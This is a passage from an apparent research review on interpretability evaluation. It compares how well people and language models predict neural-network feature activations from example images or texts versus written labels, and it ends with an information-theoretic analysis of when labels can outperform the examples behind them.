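The automatic scores matched the human ones closely, with a correlation of 0.80 across features. Each human score is noisy because it averages only about 30 answers. This noise would limit even a perfect predictor to an estimated correlation of about 0.82.

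They also used the automatic score to predict people's accuracy on untested features. In GoogLeNet and a second model, ResNet-50, they picked the 42 untested features with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, and gave 236 new participants the forced-choice task. The average score was 0.99 in the highest group and about 0.6 in the lowest. People's accuracy was close to those averages, and their accuracy on a random selection of features fell in between.

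Because they didn't have to pay people, they could score more than 70 million features in 835 models. Models that classified images more accurately tended to have lower-scoring features (a correlation of about −0.5). They also scored sparse autoencoder features, which did about as well as the original features on one GoogLeNet layer (where the originals averaged 0.91) and better on a ResNet-50 layer (0.92, compared with an average of 0.85).

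### The similarity objection

The automatic observer, DreamSim, was trained to judge resemblance, and its only information about the network comes from the reference photographs. If it accounts for nearly all the reliable variation in how well people do, people may not be learning anything specific about a feature either. They may simply see that one new photograph looks more like the pictures on the left of the screen than the pictures on the right.

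Without reference images, people picked out the strongly activating photographs at close to chance. So they were not simply choosing photographs that stood out by themselves, for example because they were sharper or had one clear subject, and the reference images do inform their answers. But the same near-chance result would be expected if people used the reference images only to match overall appearance.

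Matching by appearance, the only method the generalized context model uses, works well for predicting a feature that fires on things that look alike. It fails when a feature separates things that look alike. Tests with extreme photographs seldom reveal this failure, because the wrong answer comes from the opposite end of the feature's range. The fall in accuracy at the 99th percentile could mean that resemblance stops being enough as the test photographs move closer together, but Zimmermann and colleagues did not test that explanation.

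Activating inputs can also resemble each other for reasons unrelated to what the network has learned. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel found that the features of an untrained ResNet-50 already scored above chance. Judging by the activating photographs, these features seemed to depend heavily on colour. The average score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training images, then declined over the remaining 99 passes. They suggest that the network starts with simple detectors of colour and shape, which people find easy, and later replaces them with more complicated ones.

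Predictions about the untrained network are correct because its features do follow colour, but they are no evidence that the network has learned a concept. Label-based scores for language models have the same weakness. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap et al., 2026) concludes that a high average score does not guarantee that an autoencoder has recovered learned features, and recommends routinely scoring a randomised network for comparison. This comparison would be just as useful for scores based on examples.

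### Predicting what activates a feature least

In most of these experiments, people also saw photographs that activate the feature very weakly. In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) tested whether people could work out that end of the range without seeing examples of it.

The experiment covered 15 features from each of three layers of Inception V1 (early, middle and late). Each feature was a direction in the layer's activations, found by grouping similar activations together, because earlier work had found such directions easy for people to interpret. For each feature, 48 people saw six image crops that activated it strongly, next to nine new ones. The nine were the crop that activated the feature most in the whole collection, the crop that activated it least, and seven with middling activations. Participants picked the most activating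 of the nine, then the least, and learned the right answers.

People found the most activating crop well in all three layers. They were significantly better at finding the least activating crop in the first layer than in the other two. In the first layer, a feature's least activating images look roughly like its most activating ones with the colours swapped, such as black above orange instead of orange above black, so a person can guess what they look like. In the late layers, the least activating images seem unrelated to the most activating ones.

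Forced-choice scores are harder to interpret when participants have seen both strongly and weakly activating reference images. A participant can then choose correctly either by recognising the strongly activating photograph or by recognising that the other one belongs with the weakly activating set. The second method can work even if the participant has no idea what makes the feature fire.

These experiments also rely on information that the network discards. Borowski and colleagues measured activations before the ReLU step, which turns every negative value into zero. The lowest-activating photographs therefore differ from thousands of other non-activating ones only in how far below zero their activations fall. Some of the accuracy in these experiments may come from recognising strongly negative photographs, which would not help predict whether the feature fires on an ordinary one.

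Autoencoder features have no negative values, so there is no distinct set of lowest-activating inputs to recognise. A test of such a feature has to take its non-activating inputs from the very wide range on which the feature is zero.

### Finding the intruder passage

For language models, the main evidence comes from the intruder test, in which an observer reads five short passages and picks out the one that does not activate the feature. Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on four layers of SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters, and took the test themselves on 105 of the features. In the 2026 version of their study, they found the intruder 64% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They were right 78% of the time on passages from the highest deciles of activation. In 2025 they had reported 65% accuracy on 56 features.

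An accuracy of 64% is 55% of the way from guessing to a perfect score, which is equivalent to about 78% in a forced choice between two options. Crowd workers scored a similar 80% with photographs, but the tests differ in so many ways that the match may be a coincidence.

Scores varied widely around the average. A third of the features scored above 80%, and about one in seven scored below 30%, which is hardly better than guessing. These shares are rough because each feature's human score rests on only 10 to 20 judgements. With 15 judgements, a feature with a true accuracy of 60% would score below 47% or above 73% about a third of the time.

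Paulo and Belrose then gave the same test to language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the features much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.83. In a comparison of several models, Gemini Flash 2.0, QwQ 32B and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had correlations with people of between 0.76 and 0.80. The 8-billion-parameter Llama reached only 0.52 and found the intruder just 27% of the time, so most features look unpredictable when it is the observer.

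The two human raters also agreed with each other. On 40 features, their scores had a correlation of 0.87, and Claude's scores had correlations of 0.86 with one rater and 0.69 with the other. This comparison used only three to five trials per feature, so the difference between 0.86 and 0.69 may mean little.

The people usually scored higher than the models. Paulo and Belrose welcome this because it suggests that the models were not finding convoluted patterns that people can't see. But the models in their comparison date from 2024 and early 2025, and a stronger model might well find such patterns. A high score from it would then no longer show that a person could predict the feature.

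Accuracy fell for weakly activating passages, but less steeply for the features with the highest scores. Accuracy for those features stayed above 75% even in the weakest deciles, so their weak activations are nearly as meaningful as their strong ones.

### Intruders of a different strength

In the other version of Paulo and Belrose's test, the intruder also activates the feature but comes from a different decile than the other four passages. If a feature is either on or off and responds to a single thing, its strong and weak passages would look the same, so the score should be near chance (20%) for every pair of deciles. If a feature measures a degree, such as how angry a passage is, the score should rise with the distance between the deciles. Swapping the deciles should make no difference, because a mildly irritated passage would stand out among furious ones as well as a furious passage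 would among mildly irritated ones.

Across 3,700 features, the 70-billion-parameter Llama, acting as the observer, found the intruder 51% of the time when the four matching passages came from the highest activation decile and the intruder from the lowest. In the reverse case, with one strong passage among four weak ones, it found the intruder only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. It essentially never beat chance when the four matching passages came from a low decile.

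Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of the features cannot be both all-or-nothing and about a single thing. They do not explain the asymmetry, but it makes sense if strong passages resemble each other and weak ones vary more. A weak passage would then stand out among four strong ones, but a strong passage among four weak ones may be the clearest example of what they loosely share, so the observer picks a weak one as the odd one out instead. Observers pick the strong passage 13% of the time, so they pick each weak one about 22% of the time on average.

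If that is right, a simulator that sees only weak exemplars may not have enough to work out the feature at all.

### Agreement with label-based scores

Paulo and Belrose also compared the intruder test with two tests in which the observer works from a label. Detection is the yes-or-no test on whole passages. In fuzzing, the observer sees a passage with some tokens highlighted and decides whether those tokens activate the feature. The table gives the correlations across features, along with those for the example embedding score, which uses no label.

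| Observer in the intruder test | Features tested | Fuzzing | Detection | Example embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 105, SmolLM2 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Language model | 105, SmolLM2 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Language model | 50, Gemma 2 9B | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Language model | 230, Pythia-160M | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

The correlations with fuzzing are high, so a feature that is easy to predict from examples usually also gets a label that works. Noise in the label-based scores probably lowers the correlations, since van der Ben and colleagues showed that these scores change with details of the procedure. But a correlation compares only the order of the features, so it would be 1 even if every feature scored 20 points higher from examples than from its label.

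Detection agrees with the intruder test much less than fuzzing does in all four rows, most likely because of the highlighting. In the intruder test and fuzzing, the observer sees particular tokens highlighted, while in detection the observer sees only the passage. A feature that fires on one kind of word in many contexts would be easy to identify with highlights but hard without them.

### A similarity measure for text

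The example embedding score is the textual counterpart of Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel's automatic observer, and it bears on the similarity objection in the same way. In the 2025 version, Paulo and Belrose used a small embedding model as released, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.48 with people's intruder scores. When they used it to tell deciles of activation apart, its AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.70 if one of the deciles was the highest, and otherwise close to 0.5, the score for guessing. These results seemed at first to answer the objection, because a model built to measure similarity should have done better if people succeeded merely by noticing which passages are alike.

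The AUROC figures are weak support for this reply because they come from separating strong activations from weak ones, which shows little about how well resemblance separates passages that activate a feature from passages that don't. The similar decile test was also hard for a 70-billion-parameter language model.

Results in the 2026 version weaken the reply further. Paulo and Belrose gave a larger embedding model extra training on sets of activating and non-activating passages. Its correlation with people's scores was 0.78, slightly higher than the 0.75 of a language model taking the intruder test itself. An embedding model without the extra training reached 0.42. Similarly, when Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced DreamSim with two older image similarity measures, the correlation with people across features fell from 0.80 to 0.70 with one and about 0.50 with the other. When a crude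 similarity measure fails, the failure is evidence about the measure and reveals little about how people do the task.

However, the retrained model no longer measures resemblance in the everyday sense. It was trained on about 300 features of a different language model, with 100 sets of passages for each, and probably learned what the highlighting means and what sort of passages a feature tends to group together. Paulo and Belrose used only training features that scored above 0.7 on both fuzzing and detection, so all of them already had good labels. This may partly explain why the model's scores agree so well with fuzzing (0.87), and it could make the scores less reliable for features that people recognise but have trouble naming.

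So the objection is partly right. People and models do well on features whose activating inputs resemble each other in a way that a good similarity measure can detect. This is still successful prediction without a label. But these experiments don't show how well observers do when the non-activating items are just as similar. Paulo and Belrose did not try to match their intruders to the genuine passages in subject or wording, and with matched intruders the 64% could drop a good deal.

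### Whether the highlights gave the intruder away

The random highlights that Paulo and Belrose put in the intruder could give it away by their position. They report that many features fire on more than one token in a passage, sometimes on several in a row. Three tokens highlighted at random in a passage of 32 will be consecutive less than 1% of the time. For a feature that fires on three-token phrases, the observer could therefore find the intruder by looking for scattered highlights, without reading the text. The number of highlights is also a small clue, because Paulo and Belrose rounded down the average number in the genuine passages. If that average is 1.75, the intruder has one highlighted token.

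The close agreement between people and models doesn't rule out that both used the same clue, since they saw the same highlights. The high correlation with fuzzing doesn't rule it out either if the non-activating items in that test also have arbitrary tokens highlighted.

The variant with intruders from another decile avoids this problem, since every highlight marks a real activation. Accuracy on it never exceeded 51%, but that test is harder for other reasons, so the difference can't be attributed to the highlights. A better check would keep the ordinary intruder and highlight the tokens on which some other feature fires. Each intruder already activates at least one other feature, so its highlights would look as natural as the genuine ones, and the observer would have to notice that they mark a different pattern from those in the other examples. Removing the highlights would also help, though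 it would make the test harder for features that depend on a single word.

This is more pressing because the human raters were Paulo and Belrose themselves. They knew how they had made the intruders, including the random highlights, and they judged each feature several times. They mixed up the order so that the same feature seldom came up twice in a row, and they did not see which decile the passages came from. But someone who knows that one of the five passages has meaningless highlights may still look for them, even unintentionally. Borowski and colleagues' finding that newcomers do as well as experts is somewhat reassuring, but it concerns knowledge of neural networks in general, not of how the test works. Outside raters told only that one passage doesn't belong would give a cleaner estimate of what people can predict from the passages.

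## Examples against a label written from the same examples

Observers can predict activations from examples, but they might do just as well with a good label. Few people have tested this by comparing examples with a label written from those same examples. Gu and colleagues ran the most direct test, using image features.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

The label writer has to see every example the observer sees, along with any marks that show where the feature fired. If the observer also gets non-activating images, the label writer needs them too. Otherwise the difference in performance between examples and the label mostly measures how much the extra images help.

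The two averages also have to cover the same features. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) compares four versions of a labelling method that differ only in which 16 examples per feature they give the label writer. The label writer, a commercial model, sometimes refuses to describe a feature. After a second refusal, the feature drops out of that version's average but stays in the others, so the results also include scores that count such a feature as a guess.

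The observer should be the same model in both conditions. The label condition also depends on the model that writes the label, so a weak writer can lower the label's score even when a better label was possible. Using a strong model as both writer and observer helps, though the result still holds only for that writer.

A comparison of examples with a label must test both simulators on the same held-out items, and the simulators must need the examples or the label to answer them. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) tested language models that try to predict another model's outputs. Given only a description of the task and the names of the possible answers, the models often made the same predictions as they did with examples or explanations. On such items both simulators score about the same, which would look like evidence that the label loses no information from the examples. *Scoring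 Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines clues that let a model do well without the label on tests used to score labels. One of its controls is a scoring model trained with the label left blank, and a comparison of examples with labels needs a similar control.

Researchers most easily overlook how much effort each method is allowed. If a label writer can reason for several hundred words before settling on a sentence, but an observer predicting from the examples must answer at once, the label benefits from extra work. The permitted length of the label also matters, because a paragraph can list exceptions that a short phrase can't.

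An observer with the examples will always have one advantage over an observer with a label. The label writer has to choose a description without knowing the test items, while the observer with the examples can see how two test images differ and then check which one the examples resemble in that respect. I would keep this advantage in the comparison, because losing it is part of replacing examples with a label.

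### Pairs of similar images

Gu and colleagues used two vision models, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, and four sets of photographs: two of birds (NABirds and CUB), one of cars, and the general collection ImageNet. For each model and dataset pair, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on the model's representations of image patches. They removed features that were active too often or too rarely, and those with more than 20% of their activation on the background. They then drew 1,000 of the remaining features at random.

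Each feature came with five pairs of held-out images, and the observer had to say which image in each pair activated the feature more. The less activating image was a matched negative, so the vision model's representations of the two images had to be more alike than those of 99% of randomly chosen pairs. The more activating image had to be above the 85th percentile of the feature's activations, and the matched negative could have at most 15% of that image's activation.

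GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model from July 2026, both wrote the labels and served as the observer. To write a label, it was given the feature's most strongly activating images, each with a heat map showing where the feature fired, and had to return exactly one concise sentence. As the observer, it was given either that sentence or the images themselves, and had to answer with a single letter. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

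The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and each figure is based on 5,000 pairs. "Low" images are those that activate the feature least. "Edited" images are versions of the top images in which Gu and colleagues turned the feature down and up.

| Images | Vision model | Label | Top | Top + edited | Top + low | Top + low + edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NABirds | DINOv3 | 62.8 | 66.3 | 68.2 | 73.0 | 74.8 |
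| NABirds | SigLIP 2 | 59.8 | 61.0 | 63.8 | 67.9 | 69.2 |
| CUB | DINOv3 | 59.0 | 64.3 | 65.4 | 70.3 | 71.4 |
| CUB | SigLIP 2 | 59.1 | 63.1 | 64.8 | 69.7 | 71.1 |
| Cars | DINOv3 | 61.5 | 67.4 | 68.4 | 73.2 | 74.3 |
| Cars | SigLIP 2 | 61.4 | 65.5 | 66.0 | 69.4 | 71.0 |
| ImageNet | DINOv3 | 74.1 | 74.7 | 71.4 | 76.9 | 76.2 |
| ImageNet | SigLIP 2 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 72.3 | 73.5 | 73.9 |

The top images beat the label in all eight settings, by 0.6 to 5.9 percentage points. With 5,000 pairs, the standard error of each difference is about one point if every answer is independent. The two ImageNet gaps (0.6 and 0.7) and the SigLIP 2 gap on NABirds (1.2) are therefore too small to be statistically significant individually. The other five gaps are all at least 3.5 points, well above the standard error.

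The true standard errors are probably larger, because the five pairs for one feature share the same label and examples. If the observer always got all five right or all five wrong, the standard error would be about two points. Still, the eight settings use different features, so if images and labels were equally good, images would do better in all eight only one time in 256.

All these scores are low compared with the 92% that people reached in Borowski and colleagues' experiment on extreme photographs. With a label, the observer's score is only about a fifth of the way from chance to perfect on the CUB birds, and a little under half of the way on ImageNet.

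Gu and colleagues say that ImageNet's broader categories make the more activating image easier to pick out. The matching rule may also be less demanding on ImageNet. The dataset has 1,000 categories, so only about one random pair in a thousand shares a category, and the most similar 1% of pairs must mostly be images from different categories. A label that names a category is often enough to tell such images apart, but not to tell apart two photographs of the same kind of sparrow.

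### Which columns have the same evidence

Adding the low images raised accuracy by another 1.7 to 6.9 points. This was more than the gain from switching from a label to top images in six of the eight settings, and very slightly less in the two with cars. Most of the gain was in the bird and car datasets, which makes sense. Every photograph in a bird dataset shows a bird, so a feature's top images might all show small songbirds on branches, and the observer can't tell whether that matters. A low image of a small songbird on a branch shows that these traits alone don't activate the feature. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) uses the same idea to write labels. It pairs each top image with a similar one that activates the neuron only weakly. Given both, the label writer tends to write a more specific label.

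Only the first two score columns of the table are based on the same evidence, so it would be a mistake to subtract the label column from the last three. On NABirds with DINOv3, top and low images together score 10.2 points higher than the label, but GPT-5.6-Terra wrote that label from the top images alone, so much of the difference comes from the low images.

An appendix gives the fair figures for the richer sets of images, from a test in which the label writer saw everything the observer saw. Gu and colleagues ran this test on 200 features (1,000 pairs), all from NABirds and DINOv3.

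| Evidence given to both | Label | Images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 62.9 | 63.4 | 0.5 |
| Top + edited | 64.7 | 65.4 | 0.7 |
| Top + low | 67.3 | 69.4 | 2.1 |
| Top + low + edited | 67.1 | 72.9 | 5.8 |

Giving the label's writer the low images raised the label's accuracy by 4.4 points, so part of the images' apparent advantage in the main table came from the observer having more information. Adding the edited images did not improve the label further, but it raised the accuracy of the observer with the images by another 3.5 points. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the limit on how much one concise sentence can hold.

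With 1,000 pairs, the standard error of each gap is about two points if the two conditions are independent. The first two gaps are then well within the noise, the 2.1-point gap is about one standard error, and only the 5.8-point gap is clearly more than chance. But the observer judged the same pairs in both conditions, which should reduce the error. If the two conditions gave the same result on 80% of the pairs, for example, the standard error would be about 1.4 points, and the 2.1-point gap would still be in doubt. The answers to individual pairs would settle whether that gap is more than chance, but the published table has only the averages.

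I also expect the 5.8-point gap to shrink in a larger test. It is the largest of the four gaps, and it includes the 3.5-point gain from the edited images. In the main table, which has five times as many pairs, the edited images added 1.8 points on the same dataset and model. With a gain of that size, the gap would have been about 4 points.

The appendix also shows that the usual automatic checks on image labels are not very sensitive to improvements in the labels. One common check uses the model CLIP to measure how well the label matches the image. Another measures how much the region the label picks out overlaps with the region where the feature fired. As the label writer got more evidence, the labels became noticeably better at predicting activations, but the first score stayed between 0.202 and 0.204 and the second between 0.232 and 0.248.

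### Three results for one condition

The 63.4% for top images is one of three figures for that condition. The main table gives 66.3% for the same dataset and vision model. Another appendix table, which compares heat maps with coloured outlines for marking the active region, gives 70.6% for top images with heat maps, again on 200 NABirds features from DINOv3. With edited images added, the three figures are 65.4%, 68.2% and 72.1%. Gu and colleagues do not comment on the differences between the tables.

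The main table covers 1,000 features, so the most likely reason is that the two appendix tables use different samples of 200, one harder than average and one easier. Sampling alone may not explain the difference of 7.2 points, though, which is more than three standard errors if all the pairs are independent and about one and a half if the five pairs for each feature always go the same way. Something in the procedure might also have changed between the two runs, such as the number of example images or the version of the observer. Both explanations are plausible given Van der Ben and colleagues' work on label scores, where the random draw of examples mattered far more than the design of the autoencoder.

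The appendix comparison may understate how well images do. All four image conditions scored between 1.9 and 3.6 points lower on the 200 features than on the full 1,000, while labels written from top images scored about the same on both, 62.9% on the 200 and 62.8% on the 1,000. If the 200 were simply harder features, the label scores should have dropped too.

The gap between top images and the label is 0.5, 3.5 or 7.7 points, depending on which image result is compared with the label. The best estimate is 3.5, because it comes from the most pairs and from a single run of the benchmark. I think the rest of the appendix comparison is enough to show that images do at least as well as labels when both get richer evidence, but it is too small to show by how much.

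### What the observer was told to do

The observer with images was told to "infer the visual property consistently highlighted by the overlays" in the top images. In the versions with low or edited images, it was also asked for the property that explained the differences. As with Lindsey and colleagues' prompts, these instructions may lead the observer to settle on a label of its own, even though it answers with a single letter. An observer told only to compare the test images with the examples might do better or worse.

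The written labels were also limited to one sentence. Two sentences, or one sentence and a list of exceptions, might have closed part of the gap. Gu and colleagues did not vary the length, so their result is specific to short labels.

They tested no people. The nearest human experiment I know of is a small study in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026). It began with 21 participants and used two features of a vision autoencoder trained on bird photographs. One feature responds to leafless branches and the other to bodies of water. Participants saw five top images with the activation of each patch marked, worked out what the feature was responding to, and then scored the patches of ten more images. No group saw only a label. The analysis also excluded people whose explanations of both features were missing or very vague, who are the people most likely to have recognised something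 without being able to name it.

### Features that share their top images

Two features can have the same top images and still respond to different things, because the top images show only cases where both are strongly active. Suppose one feature responds to white tail feathers and another to a tail spread in flight. In a collection of bird photographs, the strongest examples of both might be the same twenty pictures of white-tailed birds in the air. The features would respond differently to a perched bird with a white tail or a flying bird with a dark one, but neither picture would rank near the top.

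If two features have the same exemplars, an observer makes the same predictions for both, whether it reads the images or a label written from them. Asked whether a perched bird or a flying bird activates each feature more, it picks the same image both times, so it is right about one feature and wrong about the other. Over many such pairs of features, it scores 50%. These features pull the example-label gap towards zero because both kinds of observer lack evidence, so a small gap on them doesn't show whether words are adequate.

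Gu and colleagues call such features confounded and expect them to be most common in datasets of similar things, where properties such as texture and colour tend to occur in the same patches. Low images help only if they happen to show one property without the other. A flying bird with a dark tail among the low images of the first feature would show that the feature isn't about flight, but low images that all show perched birds with dark tails wouldn't separate the two properties.

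Gu and colleagues' test would probably miss the difference between their feature for a pattern's presence and their feature for its density. An observer who wrongly thinks the presence feature tracks density will usually still choose correctly, because the pattern is also denser in an image with some of it than in one with none. A yes-or-no question about a sparsely patterned bird would reveal the mistake more readily.

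The edited images are a way of getting evidence that no collection of photographs provides. Write $h_p$ for the vision model's representation of image patch $p$, $f_k(p)$ for the activation of feature $k$ there, and $d_k$ for the feature's direction in the autoencoder. Gu and colleagues replace $h_p$ with

$$h_p' = h_p + (\gamma - 1)\, f_k(p)\, d_k.$$

Setting $\gamma = 1$ changes nothing, $\gamma = 0$ removes the feature's contribution, and $\gamma = 4$ makes it four times as strong. The method adds only this change to the original representation, so the autoencoder's errors on everything else don't affect the final image. It edits only the patches that together account for at least 80% of the feature's activation, runs the result through the rest of the vision model, and uses a separately trained decoder to turn it back into an image.

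Judging from images with high and low activations, one feature seemed related to pale tail feathers, but it could also have been responding to the tail's position, its prominence, or whether the bird was flying. Increasing the feature's activation made the tail whiter without changing the pose.

The edited images are noisy evidence. When Gu and colleagues fed them back into the vision model, the feature's activation moved in the intended direction 64.4% of the time, compared with about half for edits with no systematic effect. This may be why the gains are small. Adding edited images to the top and low images raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 points in seven of the eight settings and lowered it by 0.7 points in the eighth, ImageNet with DINOv3. In that setting, adding them to the top images alone lowered accuracy by 3.3 points.

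Even the small gains may not be entirely due to the edits. The prompt for top and low images does not mention heat maps, but the prompt that adds edited images does. Gu and colleagues' description of the setup implies that every condition included heat maps. If the observer saw them only in the last condition, the heat maps could account for some of the improvement.

### The same comparison on text

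There seems to be no published comparison of this kind for the features researchers study most, the token-by-token features inside a language model such as Claude or Gemma. Paulo and Belrose scored the same features with and without labels, but on different tasks. Other work tests only labels. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), for instance, a language model reads a label and writes five texts that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the label is scored by running the network on those texts. The same test would work with raw examples in place of the label.

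The closest match on text comes from medicine, with the opposite result. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, trained sparse autoencoders on the embeddings that a search engine uses to match medical documents with questions. Each document has a single embedding, so a feature has one activation per document instead of one per token. Their main autoencoder has 3,072 features, with at most 64 of them active on any text.

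For each feature, MedGemma, a medical language model with about 4 billion parameters, read the five documents and five search queries that activated it most, plus two documents that did not activate it. It then wrote a label consisting of a topic, a description of one or two sentences, and up to ten keywords. The observer, also MedGemma, got either this label or the same twelve texts and estimated the probability that the feature was active on a new document. Bouchacourt and Brison excluded from the new documents every passage from the articles that the examples came from. They scored the estimates by their correlation with whether the feature was actually active.

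On CURE, the collection of clinical texts used to train the autoencoder, the label scored 0.440 and the examples 0.308. The label also scored higher on five other medical collections, and on all six collections with autoencoders for two other embedding models, so it scored higher in all 18 comparisons. Two more small observers then received the same labels and examples from the main autoencoder.

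| Observer | CURE, label | CURE, examples | Other five collections, label | Other five collections, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 0.440 | 0.308 | 0.279 | 0.181 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.482 | 0.372 | 0.301 | 0.190 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.360 | 0.382 | 0.178 | 0.106 |

The figures for the other five collections are simple averages. Examples did better only for Qwen on CURE, and the difference there is small.

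Bouchacourt and Brison also report AUROC, which can be roughly compared with the forced-choice results on images. On CURE, AUROC was 0.739 for the label and 0.665 for the examples. The label's lead of 7.4 points is larger than any lead for top images in Gu and colleagues' main table.

The comparison is uneven mainly because MedGemma could reason in writing, with up to 400 tokens for the reasoning and the label together. The observer with the examples could return only a number, after reading up to 7,000 characters of documents and the five queries. It also tended to overestimate the probability that the feature was active. On CURE documents where the feature was inactive, it gave an average probability of 0.27, against 0.06 for the observer with the label. This bias doesn't lower AUROC if it affects all documents equally, so it can't be the whole explanation.

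The two studies differ in whether they used pictures or text, in the size of the observer, in whether the label was one sentence or a description with keywords, and in whether the negatives were matched or ordinary inactive documents. Neither result can show which of these differences explains the outcome. In the medical study, five medical experts also predicted activations, and their averaged answers were right on 27 of 30 passages. However, they saw only the labels, and Bouchacourt and Brison had drawn the features from the 60 with the best scores.

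## When a stated rule predicts better than the examples behind it

In Bouchacourt and Brison's medical study, MedGemma predicted activations better from a label than from the twelve texts used to write it. This is odd because the model had no other information about the feature when it wrote the label, so anything useful in the label should already have been in the texts.

### Why an ideal observer keeps the examples

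The data-processing inequality from information theory is an exact version of this point. Let $Y$ be what the observer has to predict, such as whether the feature fires on a held-out item. The mutual information $I(E;Y)$ is the average number of bits by which the exemplars $E$ reduce uncertainty about $Y$, and $I(L;Y)$ is the same quantity for the label $L$.

1. The writer works from $E$ alone. Someone who already has the exemplars therefore learns nothing more about $Y$ from the label, so $I(L;Y \mid E) = 0$. This holds even if the writer chooses some words at random, because the random choices have no connection with the feature.
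2. Adding up the information in the exemplars and the label gives the same total in either order:

$$I(E;Y) + I(L;Y \mid E) = I(L;Y) + I(E;Y \mid L).$$

3. The second term on the left is zero, by step 1. The last term on the right cannot be negative. So

$$I(L;Y) = I(E;Y) - I(E;Y \mid L) \le I(E;Y).$$

The subtracted term is the information an observer would still gain from the exemplars after reading the label. Suppose it is equally likely that a feature fires on every "stop" or only on "stop" after a negation, and the observer must predict its activation on "Stop the car". If the exemplars show which kind of feature it is, they provide one bit of information. The label provides none of this if the writer puts "the word stop" in both cases, but it provides the full bit, the most any label can, if the writer mentions the negation when there is one.

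The same conclusion holds for accuracy or any other score. An observer with the exemplars could write a label in the same way as the original and apply it as well as possible, which would give the same average score as the best use of the original label. The best use of the exemplars must score at least that well on average, so an ideal observer has a negative example-label gap only by chance on a particular set of items.

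The argument assumes that the observer knows everything the writer knows about features in general. If the writer has studied thousands of autoencoder features and the observer has studied none, the label can pass on some of that experience.

### Information that an observer can use

Real observers are far from ideal. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a family $\mathcal{V}$, the set of ways in which a particular observer can turn evidence into predictions. The observer's remaining uncertainty is the average penalty it pays with the best method $g$ in that family:

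$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{g \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log g[x](y)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ means that the observer has no evidence. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible method, this quantity is ordinary mutual information and the inequality holds, but with a smaller family the inequality can fail. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains the same information as the plain text for anyone with unlimited computing power. A reader who can't break the code learns something only after decryption. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes such processing as making existing information more usable without creating new information.

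A label can give an observer some of the information that is in the exemplars but that the observer can't extract from them. Suppose a feature fires on half of the held-out items, so an observer without evidence has one bit of uncertainty per item. If the best it can do with the exemplars is to give the right answer a probability of 0.6 every time, its remaining uncertainty is $-\log_2 0.6 = 0.74$ bits, so the exemplars reduce its uncertainty by 0.26 bits. If the label lets it reach 0.8, the reduction is 0.68 bits.

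The theory also assumes that an observer can ignore evidence that doesn't help, so usable information is never negative. Language models don't reliably ignore such evidence. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) tested five models on sorting 200 news items by topic, and the results suggest that examples can make capable models worse at a task they already do well. The effect is easy to mismeasure. For one model, a bug in the program that extracted its answers changed some scores more than the examples did.

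### What writing the label adds

Any small set of exemplars has accidental properties. Suppose a feature fires on "under someone's belt" and three of its five exemplars are about boxing. A simulator that compares whole passages, as the generalized context model does, will treat a new passage about boxing as more similar to the exemplars. Someone writing a label for what all five have in common has to leave boxing out.

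Work on classifying rows of tables provides some evidence of this kind of filtering. In *Summarize-Exemplify-Reflect* (2025), performance rose as the prompt included more examples, then declined after 16. The decline was smaller for methods that wrote rules first, perhaps because they relied less on individual cases.

Filtering can't remove a coincidental pattern that holds in nearly all the data. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, S I and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system's rule that the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" in a US Congress speech indicates a Republican speaker. The rule predicted well because 95% of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority, and it is mainly the majority party that uses the phrase. In sessions with a Democratic majority, the effect reversed.

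Writers also use knowledge from outside the examples, sometimes a great deal of it. In *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning*, Liu, Yu and He (2024) had GPT-4o write hypotheses for five classification tasks, including detecting fake hotel reviews and recognising pneumonia in medical images. In one condition the model was given 30 labelled examples, and in the other only a description of the task. The best hypothesis classified 68.6% of the test items correctly in both conditions. Even examples with swapped labels did not easily override the model's prior knowledge.

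A label writer for a network feature gets no task description, so it has less to rely on, but it can still favour familiar concepts. This should help with a feature that fires on idioms, since the writer knows many idioms that the exemplars don't include. But it would probably produce a wrong label for the feature that fires on words beginning with "sta" but apparently not on "state".

The third advantage of a label is that the observer only has to apply the pattern to a new item, without also having to find it in exemplars. *From Reasoning to Learning* (2025), a survey, cites several studies in which models did better on complex tasks after writing down an intermediate hypothesis. Parab, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction*, found that language models matched people on few-example rule puzzles when they searched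 over hypotheses, and fell well behind when they wrote a program directly.

Telling the observer to state a rule before answering may not be enough. In *Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction* (2026), a model did better on picture puzzles with that instruction, but still much worse than a version trained to infer rules. In the medical study, MedGemma could not state a rule from the texts first because it had to answer immediately.

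### Rules and direct predictions on the same puzzles

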